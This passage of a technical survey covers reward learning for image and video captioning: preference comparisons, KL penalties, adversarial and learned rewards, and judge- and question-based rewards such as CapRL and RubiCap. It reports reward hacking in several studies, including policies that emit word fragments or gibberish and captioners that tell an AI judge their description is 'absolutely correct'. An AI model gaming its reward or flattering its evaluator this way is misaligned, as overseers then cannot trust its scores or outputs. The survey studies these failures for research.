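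*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with two possible outputs, a KL-penalised policy writes each with probability proportional to π0 · p^(1/β), where π0 is the output's probability under the starting model, p is its share of the votes and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and A gets 60 per cent of the votes, the policy writes A 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, 69 per cent at β = 0.5 and 98 per cent at β = 0.1. The policy can therefore write a modest majority's choice almost every time, even though the reward model has reproduced the votes exactly.

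The paper's remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards the policy for spreading its probability, with weight α, and the other keeps it close to what the starting model finds likely, with weight β. The best policy becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α).

With α = 1, a developer can lower β to weaken the starting model's influence, and the 60 to 40 split in the votes still produces the same split in the captions. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way produced more varied text, represented a wider range of opinions and solved more hard problems when given many attempts.

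MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts raters into groups by their choices, learns a reward for each group, and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. If the two groups of caption readers have equally strong and opposite preferences, the policy produces A and B equally often. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that the method raised win rates for minority groups by over 33 per cent without making results worse for the majority.

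Neither method gives each reader the caption they want, since even a policy that writes A half the time will disappoint each group half the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that a single default cannot capture every preference among ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week. Where a developer can find out what a reader wants, for example by offering a choice of long or short captions, training on that information would be simpler than finding the right mixture.

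### Comparisons that go out of date

In the simplified model that Aouad and colleagues analysed, comparisons provide no information about an output that appears in none of them, so the best guess is that it is average. Real reward models do generalise to new outputs, but they can generalise wrongly, as with caption E. Similarly, DPO's implicit reward is unreliable for outputs that the starting model rarely produces, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

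The policy also moves towards such outputs as it trains. If raters compare 1,000 random pairs from the starting model, about two will include E. If the pairs come from the policy trained at β = 1, about 64 will. *Online collection* takes advantage of this by having people keep comparing the current policy's outputs during training. Ibarz and colleagues did this in their Atari experiments and saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model.

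Collecting new comparisons takes a lot of time, though. If a rater takes a minute per pair, ten rounds of 1,000 comparisons take about 167 hours, and training has to wait for each round or continue with an old reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. The pessimistic formula from Aouad and colleagues does not show how much online collection can achieve, because it assumes that developers choose all the pairs before they know anything about the rewards.

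An AI judge can compare new outputs at a much lower cost than human raters can. But a fixed judge is itself a learned reward, so the policy can exploit its errors, and further comparisons by the same judge may not correct them.

### Which failures come from comparing

Sycophancy is more likely to come from raters judging by what pleases them than from the comparison format itself. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that comparisons inevitably produce it, because a rater compresses many considerations into a single choice, agreement tends to accompany apparent quality, and no amount of data can separate the two. More votes from the same raters would indeed not remove a shared bias. But the GPT-4o update used ratings of single replies, and these also seem to have favoured agreement. Independent raters with time to check the facts could reduce the bias in either format.

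Over-optimisation and out-of-date data affect any learned reward that stays fixed while the policy changes. GAD's frozen discriminator failed in the same way, although it used no human comparisons. Any reward also reduces variety if the policy maximises it with too weak a penalty. Demonstrations have an advantage when people disagree, because references from the two groups would contain both kinds of caption, and a policy that matched them would keep writing both.

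The failure most specific to comparisons is that they have no absolute scale. When both captions in a comparison are false, one still wins, and the vote does not record that neither was acceptable. The reward model can then pick the best of N captions but cannot detect when all N are bad. Ratings of individual captions could supply this information.

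## Image captions with rewards learned from reference captions

*No Metrics Are Perfect* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph much like the porch example, with five captions that people wrote for it. One is "Two kids sitting on a porch with their backpacks on". Another is "A boy and a girl smiling at the camera together", which mentions neither the porch nor the backpacks. All five are correct, and so are many others that nobody wrote. *CapRL++* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images and videos, calls captioning "an inherently open-ended problem" for this reason.

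MS COCO, the usual dataset, has about five reference captions for each of roughly 120,000 photographs. A reward learned from them has to score correct captions above false ones, even when the correct ones are not among the references. This makes captioning a hard test of learning from demonstrations, even though the output is one short sentence that anyone can check against the photograph.

### Why imitation gives bland captions

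Dai, Fidler and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN*, observe that captioning models trained with SFT give similar photographs almost the same sentence. They blame maximum likelihood, which favours phrases that are frequent in the training captions. A later experiment in Li and Chen (2020), *Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning*, supports the observation, as about half of the SFT model's captions were word-for-word copies of training captions.

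Likelihood is probably only part of the cause. Suppose again that 60 per cent of the references are specific captions, spread evenly over 30 wordings, and 40 per cent are vague captions, spread evenly over four. A perfectly fitted SFT model that samples at random will write a specific caption 60 per cent of the time. But captioning systems usually search for the most likely caption. Each vague wording is five times as likely as each specific one, so such a system will write a vague caption every time.

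### Rewarding overlap with the references

The earliest rewards for captioning were formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure a caption's overlap with the reference captions. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset.

Overlap is a poor guide when the references cover so few of the correct captions. For example, the false caption C, "Two children wait at a bus stop", scores higher on word overlap than the correct caption D, "A pair of young friends rest on the front steps, schoolbags beside them". Four of C's seven words appear somewhere in the five captions that Wang and colleagues print, but only four of D's thirteen do.

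Human captions also score poorly on these measures. Dai and colleagues scored one human caption for each COCO photograph against the other human captions for that photograph. The average CIDEr was 85, compared with 102 for an SFT model.

Even so, using overlap as a reward brought large gains on the standard tests. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, started from an SFT model and repeated these steps:

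1. Sample a caption at random from the policy.
2. Generate a second caption by picking the most likely word at each step, as the system does in use.
3. Score both against the references, and change the policy in the direction (r(sampled) − r(greedy)) · ∇ log π(sampled | x).

Training makes the sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy one, and less likely otherwise. Subtracting the greedy caption's score makes individual updates less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because that score doesn't depend on which caption the policy sampled. The table shows how the choice of reward affected one model.

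| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | 28.6 | 24.1 | 90.9 | 52.3 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 106.3 | 54.3 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 94.4 | 53.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 97.7 | 55.4 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 80.5 | 51.3 |

Training on CIDEr raised every score, while training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points and lowered every other score. On COCO's official test, a combination of four models trained on CIDEr raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7.

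The policy also exploited CIDEr in early runs, gaining reward by producing fragments such as "with a". Rennie and colleagues then counted the end of the caption as a word that had to match too, and they report that this solved the problem. But Li and Chen trained a baseline with the same self-critical method, and the captions they print from it include "a white cat sitting on top of a desk with a".

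The failure is much worse for stories. In *visual storytelling*, a model writes a story based on five photographs from an album, with about one sentence for each photograph. When Wang and colleagues used METEOR as the reward, the METEOR score rose from 34.8 to 40.2, while CIDEr fell from 8.7 to 1.2. One story with an average METEOR score of 40.2 includes the lines "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the." The policy had learned to produce strings of function words, which match words in almost any reference. Training on ROUGE also produced nonsense.

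Training on CIDEr slightly lowered the CIDEr score itself, to 8.1, though it did not produce nonsense. The score probably fell because people's stories about the same photographs share few phrases. SFT models score around 100 on CIDEr for COCO captions but only about 9 for stories. Wang and colleagues found that many sensible stories scored almost zero, which gives the policy little to learn from. Overlap with the references is therefore a usable reward only where people tend to write similar things.

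### A discriminator that also sees the photograph

A learned reward could in principle recognise a good caption that shares no phrases with the references. Dai and colleagues trained a discriminator, which they call an evaluator, together with the captioning model. The evaluator turns the photograph and the caption into two lists of numbers and combines them into a probability that the caption is a person's description of that photograph. It learns from three kinds of caption:

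- human captions for the photograph, which should score high
- the policy's captions for the photograph, which should score low
- human captions for other photographs, which should also score low

Without the mismatched captions, the evaluator could reward any natural sentence, whatever the photograph showed.

The policy receives a list of random numbers along with the photograph, so it can write a different caption each time. To give the policy feedback before a caption is finished, the program completes each partial caption 16 times and averages the evaluator's scores.

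Thirty people made about 3,000 comparisons between pairs of captions. They preferred the new model's captions to the SFT model's 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the new model's captions to human ones more than 24 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the SFT model. The SFT model scored higher on the overlap metrics, with a CIDEr of 102 against the new model's 80. However, the new model also used the evaluator's scores to search for its final captions, while the SFT model used likelihood, so some of the improvement in human preference may have come from the search and not from training the policy.

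Most of the new model's errors were wrong details, such as the colour of a hat or the number of people. Dai and colleagues suggest that each detail is too rare in the training data to learn reliably, and that aiming for variety may lead the model to include details it gets wrong. The mismatched captions may also contribute. A caption for another photograph usually describes a different scene, so the evaluator can reject it without learning to check colours or count people.

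### AREL

Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to visual storytelling, with a method they call adversarial reward learning (AREL). Their dataset, VIST, contains about 40,000 training stories, and each album has five different reference stories. The reward model scores each sentence of a story separately, by combining the sentence's runs of two, three and four words with features of the matching photograph.

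Like maximum-entropy IRL, the method starts by turning the reward R into a probability distribution over stories W:

p_R(W) = exp(R(W)) / Z.

If p_demo is the distribution of human stories and π the policy, the reward model tries to minimise, and the policy to maximise,

KL(p_demo‖p_R) − KL(π‖p_R).

The reward model is therefore trying to bring p_R close to the human stories and away from the policy's, while the policy is trying to get close to p_R. The scaling constant Z is impractical to compute, but log Z appears in both terms and cancels. The reward model's update then has the same form as in Zeng and colleagues' method for language models: the average of ∇R over human stories minus its average over the policy's stories. The policy changes in the direction

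E[(R(W) − log π(W) − b) · ∇ log π(W)],

where b is a baseline that reduces noise. The term −log π(W) gives a bonus to stories that the policy rarely writes, which should help to preserve variety. Training switches between the two models every 50 or 100 steps.

The optimal policy under this objective is p_R, which doesn't depend on the starting model. Wang and colleagues found that unlimited rewards made training unstable, so they kept the reward for each sentence between −1 and 1. At the optimum, a perfect sentence could therefore be at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a random string of words. Because there are vastly more random strings than good sentences, this policy would write almost nothing but gibberish. In practice, the trained policy started from an SFT model and evidently stayed near it, which a KL penalty would have ensured more directly.

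In the human evaluation, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a human story and a machine's story for the same photographs and chose which one a person had written. Five workers judged each of 150 sets of photographs. The last column shows how often they mistook the machine's story for the human one.

| Training | METEOR | CIDEr | Mistaken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.8 | 8.7 | 22.4% |
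| BLEU as reward | 34.6 | 8.9 | 23.4% |
| CIDEr as reward | 34.9 | 8.1 | 13.8% |
| ordinary discriminator | 35.0 | 9.0 | 34.3% |
| AREL | 35.0 | 9.4 | 38.4% |

AREL improved only slightly on SFT according to the metrics, with CIDEr reaching at most 9.6 in any version, but people noticed a large improvement. In direct comparisons, they found AREL's stories more relevant to the photographs than the SFT model's 62 per cent of the time and less relevant 25 per cent of the time. They also preferred AREL's stories for expressiveness (66 to 19 per cent) and concreteness (64 to 20 per cent). Most of the improvement over SFT seems to come from having a discriminator at all, since an ordinary one produced about three-quarters of the gain in stories mistaken for human writing.

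The human tests covered one story at a time, so they could not detect a loss of variety across albums. But Wang and colleagues found that their models exaggerated what was common in the data. Parties outnumbered graduations by 6.5 to 1 in the training stories and 10.7 to 1 in the models' stories. Mentions of males outnumbered mentions of females by 2.1 to 1 in the training stories and 3.4 to 1 in the models' stories.

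In *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*, Modi and Parde (2019) retrained AREL and examined its mistakes. Their model scored 8.4 on CIDEr, compared with 9.1 for the same version in the original paper and 8.7 for the original SFT model. It scored slightly higher on METEOR, at 35.2. AREL's gains on automatic metrics are therefore no larger than the differences between training runs.

Modi and Parde also counted common faults in the test stories of AREL and two other systems. About 20 per cent of AREL's stories repeated a sentence, and 29 per cent contained lines that belong in a caption, such as "this is a picture of a man". One of the other systems, GLACNet, lowers the probability of words it has already used. It repeated itself in only 2 per cent of stories and had no caption-like lines, but they found most of its stories monotonous.

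Modi and Parde attribute AREL's repetition to the design of its policy, which writes all five sentences in parallel and so cannot base any sentence on the others. The reward model also scores each sentence separately, so it cannot penalise a second "we had a great time" for repeating the first. Modi and Parde did not count the same faults in Wang and colleagues' SFT model, so their figures do not show whether adversarial training made repetition more or less common.

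### A reward for each word

A single score for a whole caption does not identify which words are wrong. Li and Chen give an example in which a discriminator assigns 0.7 to two faulty captions, one with the wrong verb and one with the wrong object. If the policy generates "Two children wait at a bus stop" and receives a low score because "bus stop" is wrong, training makes "Two children" less likely too. Good captions that also begin with "Two children" will correct this, but only after many more samples.

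Li and Chen therefore adapted AIRL, the adversarial method that builds the policy's own probability into the discriminator. For each word w, written when the caption so far is in state s, the discriminator computes

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(w|s)), with f = g(w, s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the state after adding the word and γ discounts later rewards. The function h estimates how promising a partial caption is. The *shaping term* γh(s′) − h(s) is meant to absorb what a word owes to its position in the sentence, so that g measures the word's own contribution.

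The data do not fully determine this split, because potential shaping can move reward between g and h without changing f. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether g is useful.

Li and Chen tested g by replacing a word in a caption with a similar one, such as "bike" with "bicycle". The reward should change little when the meanings are close. The correlation between the change in reward and the closeness in meaning was 0.54 for their method, 0.15 for ordinary AIRL and 0.07 for a discriminator that scores whole sentences. They also had the model rewrite captions from the word where the reward dropped sharply. Compared with rewriting from a random word, this changed CIDEr by between −0.5 and +4.1 points, depending on which model had written the caption. The reward for each word is informative, but it does not reliably locate errors.

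Two changes to AIRL mattered more for the captions. Ordinarily, the policy update for each sampled word is multiplied by f − log π − 1. When the policy matches the discriminator's estimate, f equals log π, and the update still slightly lowers the probability of every sampled word. These effects cancel on average, but they can disturb training when each update uses only a few samples. Li and Chen add 1 to the multiplier, which makes each update zero in that case. Without this change, SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relationships in a caption with those in the references, fell from 20.4 to 18.8.

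The other change keeps the captions varied. A policy gets no reward for captions it never writes, so Li and Chen also train theirs on the words of the reference captions, giving each word more weight the more confident the discriminator is that a person wrote it. This is a form of SFT that concentrates on what the policy still gets wrong. Without it, the share of generated captions that did not appear in the training set fell from 76 to 71 per cent, and from 77 to 62 per cent on a harder version of the test with objects in unfamiliar combinations.

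The main comparison used the same network for five kinds of training. For each of 500 COCO photographs, five workers chose the best of the five captions.

| Training | SPICE | Captions with invented objects | New captions | Grammar errors | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.0 | 8.3% | 49.7% | 0.78% | 16.1% |
| overlap metric as reward | 20.7 | 11.4% | 88.5% | 5.64% | 8.7% |
| whole-sentence discriminator | 18.3 | 7.6% | 75.0% | 1.24% | 19.9% |
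| ordinary AIRL | 17.3 | 12.7% | 67.3% | 1.68% | 14.0% |
| Li and Chen's method | 20.4 | 7.2% | 76.1% | 0.75% | 41.3% |

The policy trained with an overlap metric as its reward had the highest SPICE score but was the workers' last choice. The workers preferred Li and Chen's method by a wide margin, and it did almost as well on the harder test, at 40.6 per cent. Learning a reward was not enough by itself, because captions from ordinary AIRL mentioned more objects that were not in the image than captions from SFT did, and people liked them less.

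The evidence from Flickr30K, a smaller dataset of about 32,000 photographs, is weaker. Li and Chen report only overlap metrics for it, and their model's scores were close to those of an earlier SFT model. Their model scored 55.6 on CIDEr, compared with 57.5 for the earlier one, and both scored 15.6 on SPICE.

Their measures of variety also compare captions for different photographs, so they do not show whether the policy can describe one photograph in several ways. The examples suggest that its captions for one photograph vary only slightly. The five most likely captions for a photograph of an aeroplane include "an airplane is flying in the blue sky" and "a plane is flying in the blue sky". Dai and colleagues' random input produced bigger differences between captions for the same photograph, but also phrases such as "sitting next to two men in lots of people".

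### Reference captions and modern models

The discriminator experiments of 2017 to 2020 used small recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, with vocabularies of about 7,000 to 10,000 words. Their SFT baselines wrote stiff and often clumsy sentences, so a reward for sounding human had a lot to correct. Current vision-language models, language models that also accept images, already write fluent and detailed captions.

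Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, moved closer to modern models by using CLIP as the discriminator, though their policy was still a small network. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to judge how well a text matches an image. Used directly as a reward, it encourages long captions full of repeated words. Moratelli and colleagues therefore trained it further to score COCO's reference captions higher than captions from policies that had already learned to exploit CLIP-based rewards, then froze it and trained a new policy on its scores.

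| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| CLIP | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| CLIP trained on references | 81.4 | 2.6 |

The reward learned from the references penalised most of the repetition. The captions also became more specific. When a program used each caption to search the test set for its photograph, it ranked the right one first 47 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the SFT model's captions. But the program ranked the photographs with CLIP, which gave an advantage to a policy trained on a version of CLIP, and Moratelli and colleagues did not ask people to judge the captions.

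The most direct test of authorship as a reward with a modern model gave a discouraging result. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring layer on the internal features of Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, without changing the model itself. When the layer was trained to score human captions above the policy's captions for the same images, it was right only 36 per cent of the time on a standard test of reward models, which is worse than chance. When it was used for best-of-N, it consistently picked captions with more invented content. The two sets of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the layer had learned those differences too.

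An edited copy of the same caption worked much better. If the original describes two brown horses beside a red fence, the edited version might say the fence is blue. Everything else stays the same, so the layer can only learn from the false detail. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, this reward scored 6.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on one test of reward models and roughly matched it on two others.

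Captions from other images were a poor substitute for edited ones: a layer trained only on the former separated the training pairs almost perfectly but did worse on the test than the untrained model. This supports the suspicion that Dai and colleagues' evaluator learned little about details from mismatched captions.

Moratelli and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since programmatically corrupted captions worked much worse as negatives than captions from their own policies. But their corruptions repeated, removed, swapped or replaced words at random, so a reward model trained on them would learn mostly grammar. Their policies' captions were also plainly bad, so recognising that a policy wrote a caption was nearly the same as recognising that the caption was bad. This is no longer true when the policy writes well.

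Li, Fan and colleagues found that a reward model's rank on tests of reward models did not predict how well it chose among a policy's captions. Invented content decreased only after they retrained the reward model's scoring layer on the policy's own captions, which they labelled with automatic checks. A reward model trained on references with planted errors learns to detect those errors, but the policy may make different ones.

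A related method has worked in the reverse task, generating images from text. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes a discriminator that learns to tell high-quality reference images from generated ones, and reports that training it alongside the image generator reduces reward hacking. Nobody appears to have repeated AREL's alternating training with a large captioning model, so it is uncertain whether such a model would show the same large gains in human preference.

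Some recent work uses reference captions to help judge the policy's captions, rather than as examples to resemble. In *VCap* (2026), a fixed vision-language model is given the image and a reference, and scores the policy's caption for correctness, completeness and writing. A claim that conflicts with the reference lowers the score only if the image shows that the claim is wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a similar judge, which lists the differences between the policy's caption and the reference and checks each one against the image.

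Such a reward would not penalize caption D for its unusual wording, but it would still treat the bus stop in caption C as an error. The reference now mainly determines what the judge checks. If the reference and the policy's caption both leave out the backpacks, the judge has no difference to find and may overlook the omission.

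## Image captions with rewards learned from human judgements and their substitutes

O'Neill and Bollegala (2019), in *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, argue against learning from reference captions alone, because if a photograph has hundreds of acceptable captions, five references give a model little idea of what the rest have in common. They propose a reward based on human judgements of how similar two sentences are in meaning. The judgements came from a 2017 research competition, for which people had scored pairs of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent).

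They fitted a network called InferSent to these scores, froze it, and used it to compare the policy's captions with reference captions. The reward was their similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The caption "Two youngsters are seated outside a house with their schoolbags" can therefore get a high reward when compared with caption A, "Two children sit on a porch with backpacks", although the two share few words.

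The table shows test results on MS COCO. The last column is based on Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far one sentence's words must move to match the other's in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. The paper converts this distance into a similarity score, so higher is better.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Word Mover's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | 23.7 | 84.0 | 71.5 |
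| BLEU | 34.6 | 93.4 | 73.1 |
| Word Mover's similarity | 30.1 | 98.5 | 78.4 |
| learned from human similarity scores | 31.2 | 105.7 | 80.3 |

The paper reports a gain of 6.97 points in Word Mover's similarity over the BLEU-trained model, although the test scores it lists differ by 7.17. Using the Word Mover's formula itself as the reward, without human scores, added 5.3 points, or about three-quarters of that gain. On the smaller Flickr30K dataset, the formula added only 0.7 points and the learned reward added 4.3, so the human scores seem to have mattered more there.

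This reward still needs a reference caption. A correct caption about the children's smiles would get a low score against a reference about the porch and the backpacks, because the two sentences mean different things. The people who scored the sentence pairs saw no photographs and did not say which sentence they preferred, so their scores do not measure whether a false caption is worse than a vague one. O'Neill and Bollegala also did not ask people to judge the final captions. Their main evidence comes from similarity measures, which favour a policy trained on similarity.

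### Ratings of existing captions

Developers often pay people to rate a captioning model's output, average the ratings, and never use the individual ratings again. In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) trained a model on such ratings. The ratings covered about 130,000 captions written by earlier models. For each caption, ten people answered yes or no to "Is this a good caption for the image?", and the rating was the share who answered yes.

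Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward for every caption the policy samples, and almost none of those captions has a rating. Sharma and colleagues therefore used an *off-policy* method, which learns from captions that the policy did not write. Training picks a rated caption y with probability q(y|x) and changes the policy in the direction

[π(y|x)/q(y|x)] · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where r is the caption's rating and b is the average rating in the dataset. The ratio corrects for the difference between how often training picks the caption and how often the policy would write it. Captions rated above average become more likely and those rated below average become less likely.

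Suppose the specific caption A, the vague caption B and the false caption C have ratings of 7/8, 5/8 and 1/8, and training samples each equally often. If their starting probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the multipliers on ∇ log π are 0.20, 0.13 and −0.38, so the largest change is away from the false caption.

Sharma and colleagues started from a model trained on 3.3 million web images with captions taken from their alt text. They kept the SFT loss on these captions throughout to prevent overfitting. For comparison, they tried adding only the well-rated captions to the SFT data, and fitting a reward model to the ratings.

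Six people judged each model's caption for each of 1,000 new images. Three professional raters then compared the captions with those of the original SFT model, on a scale from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better).

| Training | Approval | Informativeness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on web captions | 66.2% | – | – | – |
| SFT with well-rated captions added | 66.7% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
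| reward model fitted to ratings | 66.0% | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| ratings used directly | 68.4% | 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Using the ratings directly improved the captions modestly, but the improvement held up with new raters and new images. Adding the well-rated captions as demonstrations barely helped, probably because earlier models trained on the same data already wrote such captions readily. More than half of the resulting model's captions were identical to the original model's, compared with fewer than 16 per cent when training used the ratings directly. The low ratings seem to have provided evidence of the mistakes that captioning models tend to make, which the demonstrations lacked.

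The reward model did badly because its training data contained no malformed captions, although its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.52 with human ratings on ordinary ones. When Sharma and colleagues weighted its reward heavily, the policy produced the same caption for every image, such as an empty string or a single full stop, and the reward model predicted a rating above 0.9 for it.

Using the ratings directly avoids this failure, because only captions that people have rated can change the policy. But like DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, it gives raters no chance to give low ratings to the policy's new mistakes.

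### Comparing and correcting longer descriptions

Vision-language models usually describe an image in a paragraph that may contain twenty correct details and two invented ones. A comparison of two such paragraphs records which is better but not which details are wrong.

LLaVA-RLHF (Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use human comparisons to reduce invented details. Annotators made about 10,000 comparisons, looking for the reply with fewer invented details. The reward model was also given human-written captions of the image, so it could check a reply against them.

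RLHF-V, which Tianyu Yu and colleagues introduced in the same year, asked annotators to correct the wrong phrases in a model's reply. A version of DPO then trained the model to prefer the corrected reply to the original, with extra weight on the words that had changed. With 1,400 corrected replies, the method cut the starting model's rate of invented content by 34.8 per cent. Yu and colleagues report that it did better than LLaVA-RLHF with far fewer annotations, but the two teams started from different models, so the difference does not come from the type of feedback alone.

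RLHF-V's corrections produce pairs that differ only in the error, as planting errors in reference captions does, but the errors in RLHF-V are ones the policy itself makes.

FeedQuill (Qinghao Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces human annotators with automated checks. One program splits a description into its smallest statements, and other vision-language models check each one against the image. The method then builds preferences from both the share of statements that are correct and the number of statements, so that a model cannot score well by saying very little. Ye and colleagues report that the method reduces invented details and, on their own benchmark, produces better detailed captions than GPT-4o.

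### Judges that score the whole caption

A cheaper option is to ask a vision-language model for an overall score. CapArena, published by Kanzhi Cheng and colleagues in 2025, used more than 6,000 human comparisons to test whether such models agree with people about detailed captions. The models' judgements matched these comparisons well, and an automatic version of the test produced a ranking of models that had a 94.3 per cent correlation with the human ranking. Older metrics such as METEOR agreed reasonably well with people on individual captions but were consistently biased towards particular models.

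Ranking finished models is easier for a judge than supplying a reward, because the models being ranked were not trained to exploit the judge. *CapRL*, a 2025 paper that *CapRL++* later extended, trained a 3-billion-parameter captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on scores from two different judges. The first, UnifiedReward, gave higher scores to short captions, and the captioner's output shrank during training until it wrote only ":description". The paper suggests that UnifiedReward favored short captions because it had learned from those used to train image generators.

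The second judge, another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, preferred long captions. The policy learned to add irrelevant passages, including repeated claims that its caption was high quality.

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) reported similar self-praise in policies trained with scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge saw the image and a reference caption and scored the policy's caption from 0 to 10. Policies with 2 and 3 billion parameters learned to write that their description was "absolutely correct and complete", without describing the image. Another AI judge preferred the 3-billion-parameter policy's captions to the starting model's only 7.8 per cent of the time.

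Some whole-caption judges are still useful. With the same judge and prompt, a 7-billion-parameter policy won 67.2 per cent of comparisons with its starting model. In the video experiments in *CapRL++*, training with a Qwen3-VL judge raised a captioner's score on a set of question-answering tests from 41.2 to 44.7. The judges that failed were small, and stronger ones may be harder to exploit. But asking a judge for a score out of 10 does not prevent a policy from getting a high score by persuading the judge.

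### Questions that a text-only model must answer

*CapRL* replaces the overall score with a practical test: whether someone who has only the caption can answer questions about the image. Training works as follows:

1. A large vision-language model writes five multiple-choice questions about each image.
2. A smaller vision-language model tries each question with and without the image. A question stays only if the model tends to answer correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.
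3. The policy writes several captions for the image.
4. A text-only language model answers the questions using one caption at a time. The caption's reward is the share of correct answers.
5. The policy trains on these rewards with GRPO and a KL penalty.

The filter removes questions such as what colour a banana is, which a model could answer from general knowledge. Training worked less well in a test without the filter, because poor captions could also lead to correct answers. The answer options appear in a new random order each time, since language models tend to favour particular positions.

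For the porch photograph, the questions might be where the children are sitting and what they have with them. The text-only model can answer both from caption A but neither from caption B, and it would get the place wrong from caption C. Captions don't have to resemble a reference, so D, with its "front steps" and "schoolbags", could do as well as A.

The paper used about 75,000 images and a captioner with 3 billion parameters. The captioner's average on 11 question-answering tests rose from 39.9 to 48.3, equal to that of a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. The gains were largest for charts and infographics. On one infographic test the score rose by 24.6 points, compared with 6.5 on a general test of visual understanding. Using one question per image worked almost as well as using three. With 20,000 images, one question raised the average on a smaller set of tests from 40.6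 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5.

These tests favor the method because they work in nearly the same way as its reward, with a text-only model answering questions from captions. A more independent experiment used the captions to train other vision-language models. With the same images, models trained on the new captions averaged 59.9 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for models trained on captions from DenseFusion, an existing dataset. The captions are therefore useful as training data, though people may want something different from a caption.

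The reward penalises only errors that lead to a wrong answer. A caption that correctly mentions the porch and backpacks but adds an imaginary dog would earn full reward unless a question was about animals. *CapRL++* reports results consistent with this concern. On a benchmark that tests for invented content, the captioner's coverage of the image rose from 59.3 to 73.7, but its factual accuracy rose only from 79.3 to 80.5. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 83.8 for accuracy.

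Video captions became less precise. In one set of videos, an AI judge found that descriptions of objects covered 54.8 per cent of the reference details, up from 29.9, but it accepted 70.6 per cent of the descriptions' own details, down from 80.3. The paper attributes part of this fall to true details that the references omit, and acknowledges that longer captions also contain more invented details.

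Training on the questions alone also encourages long captions, because each extra detail might answer a question. In one run with nothing to discourage length, the program cut off more than 30 per cent of the video captioner's outputs for being too long. *CapRL++* therefore adds a reward for brevity, which starts to fall at 2,048 tokens and reaches zero at 3,072. It also rewards captions whose timestamps are valid and in order.

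The brevity reward makes training more efficient and removes some repetition, but it would still allow a description of well over 1,000 words.

### Criteria written for each image

Huang and colleagues use a different checklist, or *rubric*, for each image. Five vision-language models describe the image. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares their captions with the starting model's, treating a detail as correct if at least three of the five mention it. It writes pass-or-fail criteria for the details that the starting model missed or got wrong. Serious errors have a weight of 3, important omissions 2 and minor faults 1.

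A text-only model with 7 billion parameters checks the policy's captions against the criteria. The reward is the weight of the criteria a caption passes divided by the weight of all the criteria. For the porch photograph, the criteria might be that the caption places the children on a porch (weight 3), mentions backpacks (weight 2) and says that the children are sitting (weight 1). A caption that passes the first and third earns 4/6, or 0.67. The caption "This description is absolutely correct" earns 0 because it passes none of them.

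After training on 50,000 images, a 3-billion-parameter captioner won 67.6 per cent of comparisons with its starting model when five models supplied the criteria and 58.2 per cent when one did. With four general criteria instead, such as clarity and conciseness, it won 55.6 per cent. Both differences look real, but smaller ones in the paper may not be, because the final configuration's own score varies between 66.4 and 69.0 per cent across several of these tests.

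Much of the benefit came from knowing what the captions lacked. After the starting models rewrote their captions to meet the criteria and underwent supervised fine-tuning on the results, they won 64.0 per cent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters and 65.8 per cent at 7 billion. Using the criteria as a reward raised these figures to 68.6 and 70.8 per cent.

The paper also compared its captioner with the one from *CapRL*, which had the same starting model. GPT-4.1 preferred the new captioner's descriptions 62 per cent of the time on one set of images and 59 per cent on another. It preferred the *CapRL* captioner to the starting model on the first set (59.4 per cent) but not on the second (45.4 per cent). So captions that help a program answer questions are not always the ones a judge prefers. The *CapRL* captioner also often ended its descriptions with a statement that they should give a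 text-only model enough information to answer questions, which is no use to a human reader.

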